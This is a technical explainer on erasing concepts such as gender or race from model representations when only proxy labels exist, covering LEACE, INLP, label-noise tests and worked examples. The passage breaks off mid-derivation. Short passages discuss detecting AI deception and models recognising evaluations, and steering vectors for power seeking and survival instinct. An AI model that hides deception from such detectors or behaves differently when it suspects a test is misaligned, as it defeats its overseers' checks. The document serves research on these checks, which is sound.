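# Erasing a concept from model representations when only proxy labels exist

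## What concept erasure does and what a proxy label is

Concept erasure methods edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. They grew out of work on fair classification, and researchers now also use them to find out which attributes a model relies on, by removing one and observing how the model's behaviour changes. The function that does the editing, called an eraser, is fitted on examples labelled with the attribute. Those labels are often unavailable, so people use a substitute, called a proxy label, such as a tweet's dialect in place of its author's race. An eraser fitted on a proxy label may not remove the attribute itself.

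### Reading an attribute from a representation

For each input, a language model computes vectors of numbers, its internal activations. Such a vector is called the representation, written X. BERT, an early Google language model used for tests in much of the erasure literature, produces a vector of 768 numbers for a short text. Smaller classifiers can then work from that vector without access to the text.

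The standard example is a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from an online biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the job, and trained classifiers on the rest. In an invented example, the classifier must predict that Nancy Lee is a nurse from text that mentions patient support and weight loss surgery. A recruiter might use such a tool to find candidates and would want it to ignore gender, but the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons as surgeons and only 54.5% of female ones. This difference between groups in the true positive rate is called the TPR gap. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have worsened an existing imbalance.

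De-Arteaga and colleagues tried deleting words that give gender away, removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "ms" from the biographies. This shrank the gaps but did not close them. They then trained new classifiers to guess gender from the scrubbed biographies, on a sample balanced so that random guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only which words appeared reached 65.5%, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Words like "husband" and "women" revealed some of the information, but so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. They compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal whether the candidate is a man or a woman.

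A probe is a classifier trained to find out whether a representation contains an attribute. An attribute is readable from a representation when a probe predicts it better than a constant guess would on examples outside the probe's training data. Whether an attribute is readable therefore depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe, which only compares a weighted sum of the numbers in X with a threshold, may fail where a small neural network succeeds.

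Representations also encode attributes that no one intended them to encode. DeepMoji is an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained probes on its vectors and recovered the writer's race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age group with 67.1%.

### The aim of erasure, and linear guardedness

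Call the attribute to remove the concept, Z, and call whatever the representation should still predict, such as occupation, the task label, Y. An eraser f should take out Z and leave the rest. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, put this as an optimisation problem, which in the present notation reads

$$\max_f \; I(f(X);X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(f(X);Z) \le \epsilon .$$

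Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and ε is a small number. Both parts are needed because an eraser that outputs random numbers would remove the concept perfectly but also remove everything else. Y does not appear because the erased representation is meant for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Chowdhury and colleagues also show that, under assumptions that include a finite set of possible representations, perfect erasure can preserve at most H(X|Z), the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least as much information as X carries about Z.

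Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and many methods instead target a weaker goal called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts Z from the representation better than a constant guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes the constant guess as one that ignores X and predicts from the proportions of the labels.

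Checking every possible linear classifier sounds hopeless. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that nobody has to, because the following conditions are equivalent:

- no linear classifier predicts Z better than a constant guess;
- every class of Z has the same mean representation;
- every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z.

A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the mean of that class. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output (Jensen's inequality). So the classifier's loss on the real data can be no lower than it would be if every biography sat exactly at its class mean. If the women's mean and the men's mean were equal, all the biographies would then sit at the same point, and the classifier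 would have to give them all the same output.

The converse assumes that a constant guess already achieves the lowest cross-entropy loss. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights must then be zero at that guess, which happens only if each class has the same mean as the rest of the data. If the means differed, tilting the classifier slightly along the difference would lower the loss.

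The link to covariance is one line of algebra. Code the concept as indicators, with Z_j equal to 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=P(Z=j)\,\big(E[X_i\mid Z=j]-E[X_i]\big).$$

Every class has some members, so the left side is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. Suppose half the biographies are of women, and one coordinate of X averages 3 for women and 1 for men. The overall mean is 2, and the coordinate's covariance with the indicator for women is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. An eraser has to make this covariance zero for every coordinate.

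### The LEACE formula

The numbers to bring to zero form the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ. An eraser that multiplies each representation by a matrix P and adds a constant turns this matrix into PΣ_XZ, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do, including the zero matrix. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the choice that moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

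$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,(x-E[X]).$$

Working from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean from x. It then applies the whitening matrix W (the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X), which rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and no two coordinates correlate. The projection keeps only the part of the vector in the directions correlated with the concept. A concept with two classes has one such direction. W⁺ (the pseudoinverse of W) then undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result from x gives the erased representation.

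Whitening keeps the edit small. Guardedness determines which directions must be removed, but not where the edited points should end up. Earlier methods projected each point orthogonally onto the remaining subspace. LEACE uses the correlations between coordinates to keep the points closer, on average, to where they started.

Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance on BERT representations of the biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the TPR gap, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guardedness limits how well linear classifiers can predict gender, but it does not by itself make a profession classifier treat the two groups alike.

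### Other erasers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older method with the same goal. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the concept, then project the representations onto its nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its output. A new classifier can usually still predict the concept from a different direction, so they repeat both steps until no new classifier beats the majority guess. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. For the BERT biographies they used 300 classifiers. INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary because a classifier's direction need not be the difference between the class means, which is the only thing that has to be removed. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (18 classes, such as noun and verb) from BERT, 20 rounds of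 INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the concept partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) describes spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix. This sorts the directions in X by how strongly they covary with the concept, and SAL projects away the top few. On word vectors, removing two directions reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.2%. Removing every direction with a non-zero singular value satisfies the condition on P above and guarantees linear guardedness, as LEACE does. But SAL skips the whitening step, so it changes the representation more than LEACE does.

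Adversarial training is meant to erase a concept while the model is being trained. One network learns the task while a second, the adversary, learns to predict the concept from the first network's representations. Gradient reversal trains the first network to make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg found that an adversary's failure is weak evidence that the concept has been erased. In one run, the adversary scored 49.0% on race, but an attacker, a new classifier of the same design trained afterwards, scored 56.0%.

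### Where the labels come from

All of these methods take Z as given. This assumption is explicit in the theory. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), for example, begins from a "ground-truth labeling function" that assigns every input its class. In practice the available label is often a proxy, A. Elazar and Goldberg, whose 84.7% accuracy for race is quoted above, had no record of anyone's race, so they used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. The same benchmark is still in use, and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that its race labels come from dialect and are not self-reported. The gender labels in the biographies are also proxies. Nobody collected self-identified gender, so "he" and "she" in the text stand in for it (*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, 2024).

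Erasure is most clearly needed when a model helps to screen résumés, set insurance rates or grant credit. A company that passes representations on to its customers may also want to remove sensitive attributes from them first. These organisations may not hold true labels, because applicants may decline to state their race and European data protection law places special restrictions on processing data about racial or ethnic origin. Holding the labels is also a privacy risk, so Shao and colleagues consider it an advantage of SAL that it needs relatively few.

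Labels can also be expensive to collect. The corpus with dialect labels covers 2.8 million Twitter users. Elazar and Goldberg took gender and age labels from a dataset of only 436 users, for which annotators had looked up each person's LinkedIn profile. They would have preferred to study credit, insurance or hiring, but knew of no public dataset with both the task labels and the protected attributes.

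Some concepts can't be observed. For example, safety researchers would like to remove deception, or the recognition that a prompt is a test, from a model's representations to see how the model behaves without it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. As a substitute, researchers usually tell a model to answer falsely and label the answer deceptive. That label records only that the model was told to answer falsely, which the model may represent differently from deceiving without being told to.

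For evaluation awareness, the convenient proxy label is the prompt's source, either a benchmark or an ordinary user. But a model can mistake a benchmark question for a real request, or the reverse, and then the label doesn't match what the model represents. Testing a probe on unfamiliar data is a partial check. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) tested its probe directions on a separate dataset, SAD-Stages Oversight, to see whether they isolated evaluation awareness outside the data that produced them.

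### Three outcomes to watch for

Residual leakage is information about the concept that a classifier can still read after erasure. It occurs even with perfect labels. On the word vectors where INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Subgroups can also leak, because guardedness is an average over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may be able to read gender among the nurses even if it can't across all biographies.

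Erasers built to stop nonlinear classifiers have improved quickly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that after the best earlier methods, classifiers still predicted gender and race 8 to 14 points above chance. Their own method brought accuracy close to chance. On the BERT biographies, Simai and colleagues have since reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance for that dataset, while keeping about 74% accuracy on professions.

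Proxy-specific erasure makes the proxy label unpredictable but leaves the concept predictable. The labels enter the LEACE formula only through Σ_XZ, so fitting the eraser on the proxy A instead of the concept Z gives the full guarantee for A and none for Z. For example, an eraser fitted on dialect could equalise the means of the two dialects but leave race predictable from the places and topics that people mention. The erasure would look completely successful when tested with probes trained on the dialect labels. Only a true-label sample, a small set of examples carefully labelled for the concept itself, can reveal the failure.

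Collateral damage is the loss of information other than the concept, especially information about the task, and it depends heavily on the choice of eraser. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and measured how badly it then predicted text, in bits per byte. The model scored 0.69 before erasure, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL, which is worse than predicting from word frequencies alone (2.90). Both erasers remove the same linear information about the concept, so SAL's higher score comes from greater damage to other information.

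A proxy label can cause further damage because it may correlate with features that the concept does not. For example, benchmark prompts are often multiple-choice questions. An eraser fitted to the difference between these prompts and ordinary requests could remove the information that a prompt is multiple-choice, which the model needs to answer it, and leave in place whatever marks the prompt as a test.

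## Finding out how the proxy label differs from the concept

How an eraser fails depends on the errors in its labels, so before choosing an eraser it is worth checking where the proxy label disagrees with the concept and whether the disagreements follow a pattern. A few hundred carefully labelled examples are enough for a first answer.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on learning with noisy labels. Its basic quantity is the probability that an example with true class z and representation x receives the proxy label a:

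$$T_{z,a}(x)=P(A=a\mid Z=z,\;X=x).$$

Noise is class-conditional when this probability depends on z but not on x. Suppose a clerk copies gender from paper forms and ticks the wrong box for 5% of women and 2% of men, whatever else the forms contain. Once you know a person's true gender, nothing else about them helps you guess whether the clerk made a mistake.

Noise is feature-dependent when the probability of an error also varies with x, as when dialect is used as a label for race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, point out that use of African-American English correlates with lower income and education, so a dialect label will tend to miss highly paid Black authors more often than lower-paid ones. If the representation also encodes signs of income, the errors are correlated with X.

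Human annotators usually make feature-dependent errors. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose true classes are known. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and they confused similar-looking classes, such as trucks and cars, far more often than others. Feature-dependent errors also harm ordinary classifiers more. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that classifiers tolerate uniform or class-conditional noise up to a tipping point, but even a little noise can lower accuracy significantly when it is concentrated in particular kinds of example.

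A proxy has partial coverage when it records only one facet of the concept. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) notes that not all African Americans speak African-American English, and not all of its speakers are African American. Race can also show in text in ways unrelated to dialect, such as which sports people post about. In the formula above, partial coverage looks like feature-dependent noise, because the Black authors who write standard English have similar representations and the proxy mislabels most of them. However, measuring dialect more accurately would not correct these errors, so they need a different remedy.

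Labels are coarse when they merge classes that the concept distinguishes. The category "Asian", for example, covers people of Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern origin. A coarse label can be accurate by its own definition and still hide differences that the representation encodes. But finer labels tend to be less accurate. On a second image set, CIFAR-100, the workers in Wei and colleagues' study mislabeled 25.6% of images by broad category (20 options) and 40.2% by narrow category (100 options).

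A proxy can have several of these problems at once. A linear eraser for a two-class concept can tolerate class-conditional noise, but the other three problems can make it remove the wrong direction or too few directions.

### The proxies in four standard benchmarks

The dialect labels used as a proxy for race in erasure benchmarks come from DIAL, a corpus of tweets, and depend on each user's location and words. Blodgett and colleagues took tweets from 2013 with coordinates and looked up the census block group (typically 600 to 3,000 people) each was sent from. They averaged the racial composition of these areas over each user's tweets and called the result a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the user and the neighbourhood.

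They then fitted a model with one word distribution for each of four groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian). The model treats each tweet as a mixture of the four. The mixture starts near the average for the author's neighbourhood, but the words in the tweet can shift it. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood may therefore get a low score for African-American English if it contains none of the associated words. Elazar and Goldberg kept only annotations with confidence above 80%.

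This label is likely to have both partial coverage and feature-dependent errors. It depends partly on the same words that the encoder reads, and Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that it is highly correlated with the language used. The 80% cut-off also discards ambiguous tweets, which makes race look easier to predict than it would be across all authors. The location data add other errors because, as Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar point out, census figures go out of date, people who share their location are not typical of Twitter users, and people tweet away from home.

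Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also compared labels of this type with the self-reported race of about 4,100 Twitter users they surveyed. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of a group above a random non-member (chance is 0.5). Classifiers trained on DIAL authors reached an average AUC of 0.970 across the four groups when tested on other DIAL authors. The DIAL-trained classifier reached only 0.729 when identifying African Americans in the survey. A version trained on individual tweets reached 0.802, and a classifier trained on the survey's own, much smaller sample reached 0.866. Differences between the two populations may explain part of the drop, but how well a classifier predicts the dialect label is still a poor indicator of how well it predicts race.

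The pronoun-based gender labels in *Bias in Bios* probably contain fewer errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues call them "(likely) self-identified" because people usually write such third-person biographies about themselves. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) describes the labels as coming from a list of pronouns and names, and reports that a similar word list agrees with them for over 96% of biographies. The labels differ from gender mainly in being binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves write that a binary label "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions".

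Researchers test many erasers on word vectors from the GloVe collection, whose gender labels are computed from the vectors themselves. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and measured how far each word's vector extends along the direction from "she" to "he". The 7,500 words at the "he" end became the male class, and the 7,500 at the "she" end became the female class. This explains why a linear classifier scores perfectly before erasure. Shao and colleagues found that a standard clustering algorithm recovers both classes perfectly without any labels, and they call the dataset "trivial to debias".

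If the concept is the gender that people associate with a word, the GloVe label has partial coverage, because it records a single direction and leaves out most of the vocabulary. Any errors must also be feature-dependent, because the word's vector determines the label. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to any proxy computed from the text that the model reads.

A newer benchmark, from *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), infers gender from the display names of users on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The task is to predict whether an answer is helpful. The researchers extracted a likely first name from each display name, looked it up in lists of baby names registered in England and Wales since 1996, and kept only unambiguous matches. This left few users with a gender label. The training set for Stack Overflow, the programming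 site, has 5,788 users labelled by gender and 139,952 labelled by reputation, though some of this difference may come from balancing the classes.

Names that are common in other countries or among older people are less likely to match. India is one of the five most frequent countries on Stack Overflow, and nationality and age probably affect how people write. So which labels are missing, and quite possibly which are wrong, likely depends on the features. The label is also binary, and Shao and colleagues warn against treating any of their attributes as definitive demographics.

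### Estimating the error rates

The first step is to define the concept so that an annotator can apply it to a single example. The second is to draw a random sample from all the data that the eraser will process, including examples for which the proxy is missing or uncertain. A sample taken only from tweets above the 80% cut-off would make the dialect label look more accurate than it is. Annotators should label the sample without seeing the proxy label, and they should use finer classes than the proxy does. The finer classes are needed to tell whether the proxy merges groups that the representation separates.

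Asking people directly is the best way to label attributes they know about themselves. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar paid $3 per participant, and at that rate 500 labels would cost $1,500. When outsiders have to judge, several annotators are better than one. A majority vote of three workers cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from about 18% to 9%, which is still high enough to matter if the vote is used as the ground truth.

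In this invented example, the concept is race, the proxy is dialect, and 500 authors have reported their race. The table gives the proxy's error rate for each true class, with 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula, which works well for small proportions.

| True class | Labelled African-American English | Labelled Standard American English | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
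| Black (200 authors) | 140 | 60 | 30% | 24–37% |
| White (300 authors) | 15 | 285 | 5% | 3–8% |

The sample is large enough to show that the proxy mislabels far more Black authors than white authors. But we can't tell from the table alone whether the noise is class-conditional, because the 60 mislabelled Black authors could be a random 30% of the Black authors or could all be lawyers.

### Testing whether the errors depend on features

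Under class-conditional noise, the proxy label and the representation are independent once the true class is fixed. This can be tested directly. Take the authors of one true class and train a probe to predict from X which of them the proxy mislabels. If the probe beats chance on authors it was not trained on, the noise is feature-dependent. For the 200 Black authors, the steps are:

1. Mark the 60 authors whom the proxy mislabels.
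2. Compress X, since 768 numbers are too many for 200 examples. Twenty principal components, computed on the large unlabelled dataset, would do.
3. Train a logistic regression with cross-validation, so that each author's score comes from a probe that never saw that author, and compute the AUC.
4. Shuffle the marks at random, repeat step 3 a thousand times, and count how often the shuffled data give an AUC as high as the real one.

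If the AUC is 0.70 with 60 errors and 140 correct labels, the 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.78. This excludes 0.5, so these errors depend on features. If the same test on the white authors gives 0.60 with only 15 errors, the interval is 0.44 to 0.76, and the result is inconclusive. With 15 errors, the AUC would have to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

The second result is a reason to look for more labelling errors, and it would be wrong to report it as evidence of class-conditional noise. In the example, about 10% of the authors labelled as African-American English speakers are white, so collecting true labels from that group finds mislabelled white authors about three times as fast as random sampling. The extra authors can be included in the error-rate table only if they are reweighted. The test remains valid with them, because under class-conditional noise X is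 independent of the proxy label within each true class, however many authors are sampled from each label.

Clustering shows where the label errors are. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each true class into five clusters by representation and estimated the error rates in each cluster. If the noise were class-conditional, meaning that errors depended only on the true class, every cluster of a class would have the same rates, apart from chance variation. The rates differed visibly, and a test rejected class-conditional noise with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

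In the example, two clusters of Black authors might have 18 errors out of 110 (16%, interval 11–24%) and 42 out of 90 (47%, interval 37–57%). The next step is to read the second cluster's tweets. If they are in standard English, the problem is partial coverage. If they contain African-American English that the labelling model missed, perhaps because of unusual spellings, a better dialect classifier would help.

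A positive result can also mean that the true classes are too coarse. Suppose the class "Black" includes recent immigrants and people born in the United States, and the proxy's error rate is constant within each group but differs between them. The noise is then class-conditional if the groups are treated as separate classes, but looks feature-dependent when they are merged. Repeating the test within each group distinguishes the two explanations if the sample is large enough.

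Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, offer a second test, which makes use of the large proxy-labelled dataset. If X carries no information about A beyond what Z carries, then no classifier working from X can predict A better than someone who knows Z and always guesses the most common proxy label for that class. The classifier's error rate in predicting the proxy therefore has a minimum:

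$$\text{error}\;\ge\;1-\sum_z P(Z=z)\,\max_a P(A=a\mid Z=z).$$

In the example, 40% of the authors are Black and 60% are white, so the minimum error is 1 − (0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.15, with an interval of 12–18%. If a probe trained on a million labelled tweets predicts the dialect label of new authors with an error of 8%, the probe must have learned some of the proxy's mistakes, so the noise can't be class-conditional. The test tweets have to come from authors outside the training data, because the probe could otherwise recognise individual authors, whose tweets share the same neighbourhood average.

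Chen and colleagues applied this test to Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with noisy labels. The minimum error under class-conditional noise was 38%, but their network reached 16%, which is evidence against class-conditional noise. An error above the minimum doesn't show that the noise is class-conditional, since the probe may just be weak.

### When nobody can supply true labels

Sometimes even a small sample of true labels is unavailable, for legal reasons or because the concept is unobservable. Researchers have tried to estimate the error rates from the noisy labels alone, but Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, warn that this is hard in practice and gives little indication of how reliable the estimates are. Their tests distinguish class-conditional from uniform noise, so the tests do not show whether the errors depend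 on features.

Several proxies together can do more than one. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, estimate error rates from three proxies whose errors are independent given the true class:

$$P(A_1=a_1,A_2=a_2,A_3=a_3)=\sum_z P(Z=z)\prod_{i=1}^{3}P(A_i=a_i\mid Z=z).$$

Three proxies are needed to get as many equations as unknowns. For a two-class concept, the unknowns are the share of one class and two error rates per proxy, so three proxies give seven unknowns. Three two-valued proxies have eight possible combinations of labels, whose frequencies sum to one, so they also give seven equations. Two proxies would give only three equations for five unknowns. Each proxy must also be informative, but it need not be accurate. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, proxies with an accuracy of about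 69% were enough.

The independence assumption is the weak point. The DIAL dialect label uses neighbourhood as an input, so dialect, neighbourhood and surname are not three separate sources for race. Two proxies that both fail for wealthy Black authors also violate the assumption. When it is violated, the equations still have a solution, but that solution describes whatever the proxies have in common, which may not be the concept.

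Treating a single proxy as the truth can make models look fairer than they are. When Zhu and colleagues predicted race from surnames on COMPAS, some models had an apparent disparity between racial groups of 0.02, while the true disparity was above 0.10. The proxy also made the less fair of two types of model look like the fairer one.

Another option is to test the erasure on a related dataset that has true labels, after deliberately corrupting them. The corruption should include errors that depend on the features, and Chen and colleagues give a method for generating these. They train a network on the clean labels, average its predictions over training, and find the examples with the highest average probability of belonging to a wrong class. They then relabel those examples as that class. If the eraser fails at error rates that are plausible for the real proxy, its success on the proxy label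 is not evidence that it removed the concept.

For deception, there may be no suitable dataset to practice on. If so, claiming only to have removed what the label records is safer than claiming to have removed deception.

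## What a linear eraser removes when its labels are wrong

If labelling errors depend only on the true class, an eraser fitted on a proxy for a two-class concept removes the same direction as one fitted on true labels, but needs more data to find it. If the errors also depend on other features, the direction changes, and the eraser leaves part of the concept in place and removes part of something else. Both results follow from the requirement that a linear eraser reduce the cross-covariance between representation and label to zero.

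### How errors change the covariance

Let Z be 1 for members of a class and 0 for everyone else, and let A be the proxy for it. Call the false positive rate a, so that a = P(A=1 | Z=0), and the false negative rate b, so that b = P(A=0 | Z=1). The average proxy label is a for non-members and 1 − b for members, or in one line:

$$E[A\mid Z]=a+(1-a-b)\,Z.$$

The law of total covariance splits the covariance between X and A into a part that comes from differences between the true classes and a part that arises within them:

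$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,A)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[X\mid Z],\,E[A\mid Z]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,A\mid Z)\big].$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,A)=(1-a-b)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,A\mid Z)\big].$$

Under class-conditional noise the last term is zero, because the errors are independent of X within each true class. The proxy covariance is therefore the true covariance multiplied by a constant. The LEACE formula depends on the labels only through the directions this covariance spans, which scaling doesn't change, so the proxy gives the same eraser as the true labels, and computing it doesn't require knowing a or b. The exception is a + b = 1, when members and non-members receive the label equally often and it carries no information about the concept.

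The argument also applies to other erasers. An erased representation f(X) is still computed from X, so the same equation holds with f(X) in place of X. If f(X) has zero covariance with the proxy, it also has zero covariance with the concept.

INLP can stop too early when labels are wrong, because it aims only to keep any linear classifier from beating a majority guess. Suppose a proxy misses 60% of the members and wrongly includes 10% of the non-members. Most members are then labeled "non-member", so even someone who knew everyone's true class would predict the labels best by always guessing "non-member". A procedure that stops at majority accuracy would stop before its first projection, even though the proxy labels retain 30% of the true labels' covariance with the representations. Checking cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy would reveal this remaining covariance.

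Parts of this result are well established in research on noisy labels. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that flipping every label with the same probability σ multiplies the direction of a mean-based classifier by 1 − 2σ, which leaves the classifier unchanged. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) allows unequal error rates and shows that the difference between two groups' average scores shrinks to 1 − α − β times its true value, where α and β are the shares of mislabelled members in the two labelled groups. Applying this to each coordinate of X gives the same factor for the difference between the class means.

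These shares are easy to confuse with error rates. In the invented dialect example, the proxy mislabels 5% of white authors and 30% of Black authors, so random errors at those rates would shrink the covariance to 0.65 of its true value. But about 10% of the authors labelled as African-American English speakers are white, and about 17% of the others are Black, so the difference in means shrinks to 0.73 of its true value. The covariance and the difference in means still have the same direction.

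Methods that skip the centring step need an extra correction when the two error rates are unequal. The correction in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) uses raw label-weighted averages, so it has to subtract a multiple of the mean representation as well as divide by the same factor, one minus the sum of the two error rates. A covariance doesn't need this subtraction because the mean has already been removed.

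### Random errors make labels less valuable

The shrinking matters because samples are finite. With n labels, the estimated covariance between one coordinate and the proxy has a random error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(A)/n}.$$

Wrong labels barely change this error, but they multiply the quantity being estimated by 1 − a − b. Matching the precision of true labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many proxy labels. This factor is 2.8 when both error rates are 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. If the proxy's classes differ in size from the true ones, the exact factor also includes Var(A)/Var(Z), which lowers it from 2.4 to 2.1 for the dialect rates above.

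An eraser fitted on too few labels leaves part of the concept in new data. Suppose a whitened representation has 768 coordinates and two equally large classes, and a linear regression on X explains half the variance of the true label. An eraser fitted on 10,000 true labels would leave about 36% of the concept's covariance in new data, only because it estimates the direction imprecisely. With 10,000 proxy labels at 30% error in both classes, about 70% would remain, and getting back to 36% would take 62,500 proxy labels. The remaining covariance would not show up in the training data, where the covariance with the proxy is exactly zero in every case.

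van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, prove a general result of the same kind. Noise that a linear map can undo changes the constants in their learning bounds but not the rate at which more data helps. They derive a buying rule from it: start with the labels for which price times the squared size of the corrected loss is lowest. For an eraser, the equivalent is to compare price divided by (1 − a − b)². A proxy with 30% error in both classes is worth buying if it costs less than about a sixth of a true label. If the proxy is nearly free, as with a million dialect labels, even high random error rates are affordable.

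The closest published test of the derivation comes from steering, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector is usually the difference between the mean activations of examples with and without the behaviour, which is also the direction a linear eraser has to remove. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct, using 800 pairs of answers for each behaviour. They then swapped the labels in up to 40% of the pairs.

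The vectors became much shorter but hardly turned, as the equation predicts. Steering got noticeably worse once more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped, mainly because a shorter vector pushes less. An eraser ignores length, so the shortening alone would not affect it. Anderson and colleagues also tried a robust average, which gives less weight to outlying examples. It restored much of the length but barely changed the angle, so it would do little for an eraser.

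### Concepts with several classes

With more than two classes, the error rates form a matrix T, whose entry in row z and column a is the probability that an example of class z receives the proxy label a. The same derivation gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,A)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)\,T+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,A\mid Z)\big].$$

Suppose again that the noise is class-conditional, so the last term is zero. The columns of Cov(X,A) are then linear combinations of the columns of Cov(X,Z). If T is invertible, the original columns can be recovered from these combinations, so the two sets span the same subspace and the eraser is unchanged. Van Rooyen and Williamson call this kind of noise reconstructible. Their corrections require estimating every error rate to compute the inverse of T, whereas erasure only requires that the inverse exist.

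Merging classes makes T non-invertible. Suppose a third of the authors are Chinese, a third are Indian and a third are neither, and the proxy records only "Asian" or "other". In two whitened coordinates, let the class means be:

| Class | Mean before erasure | Mean after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Other | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Chinese | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Indian | (−0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

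The mean of the merged class is (−0.5, 0), so the proxy covaries only with the first coordinate, and the eraser removes only that coordinate. No linear probe can then distinguish "Asian" from "other", but the difference between Chinese and Indian authors is as large as before. Erasing three classes generally requires removing two directions, and a two-class proxy can identify only one. The merged label would be enough if Chinese and Indian authors had the same mean, or if their means differed only along the direction the eraser removes.

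Frequent confusion between two particular classes nearly merges them. If annotators swap Chinese and Indian authors 40% of the time, T is still invertible, but the covariance along the direction that separates the two groups shrinks to a fifth. Finding that direction then takes 25 times as many labels, while finding the direction that separates both groups from everyone else takes no extra labels. Wei and colleagues found that human annotators do make errors like this. An average error rate can therefore look harmless even when one of the directions is almost lost.

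### Errors that follow other features

When label errors depend on the features, the term E[Cov(X,A | Z)] can point in any direction. Its effect is easiest to follow in two whitened coordinates. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that on standardised data LEACE projects out the difference between the two class means, so the calculation requires only that projection.

Suppose half the authors are Black and half are white. Race lies along the first coordinate, with which it has a covariance of 0.4, and the second coordinate measures how informal the writing is, which is unrelated to race. The proxy is a dialect label with error rates of 12.5% in both groups, so 1 − a − b is 0.75. Within each group, the labelling program detects African-American English more often in informal tweets, which adds a covariance of 0.15 with the second coordinate:

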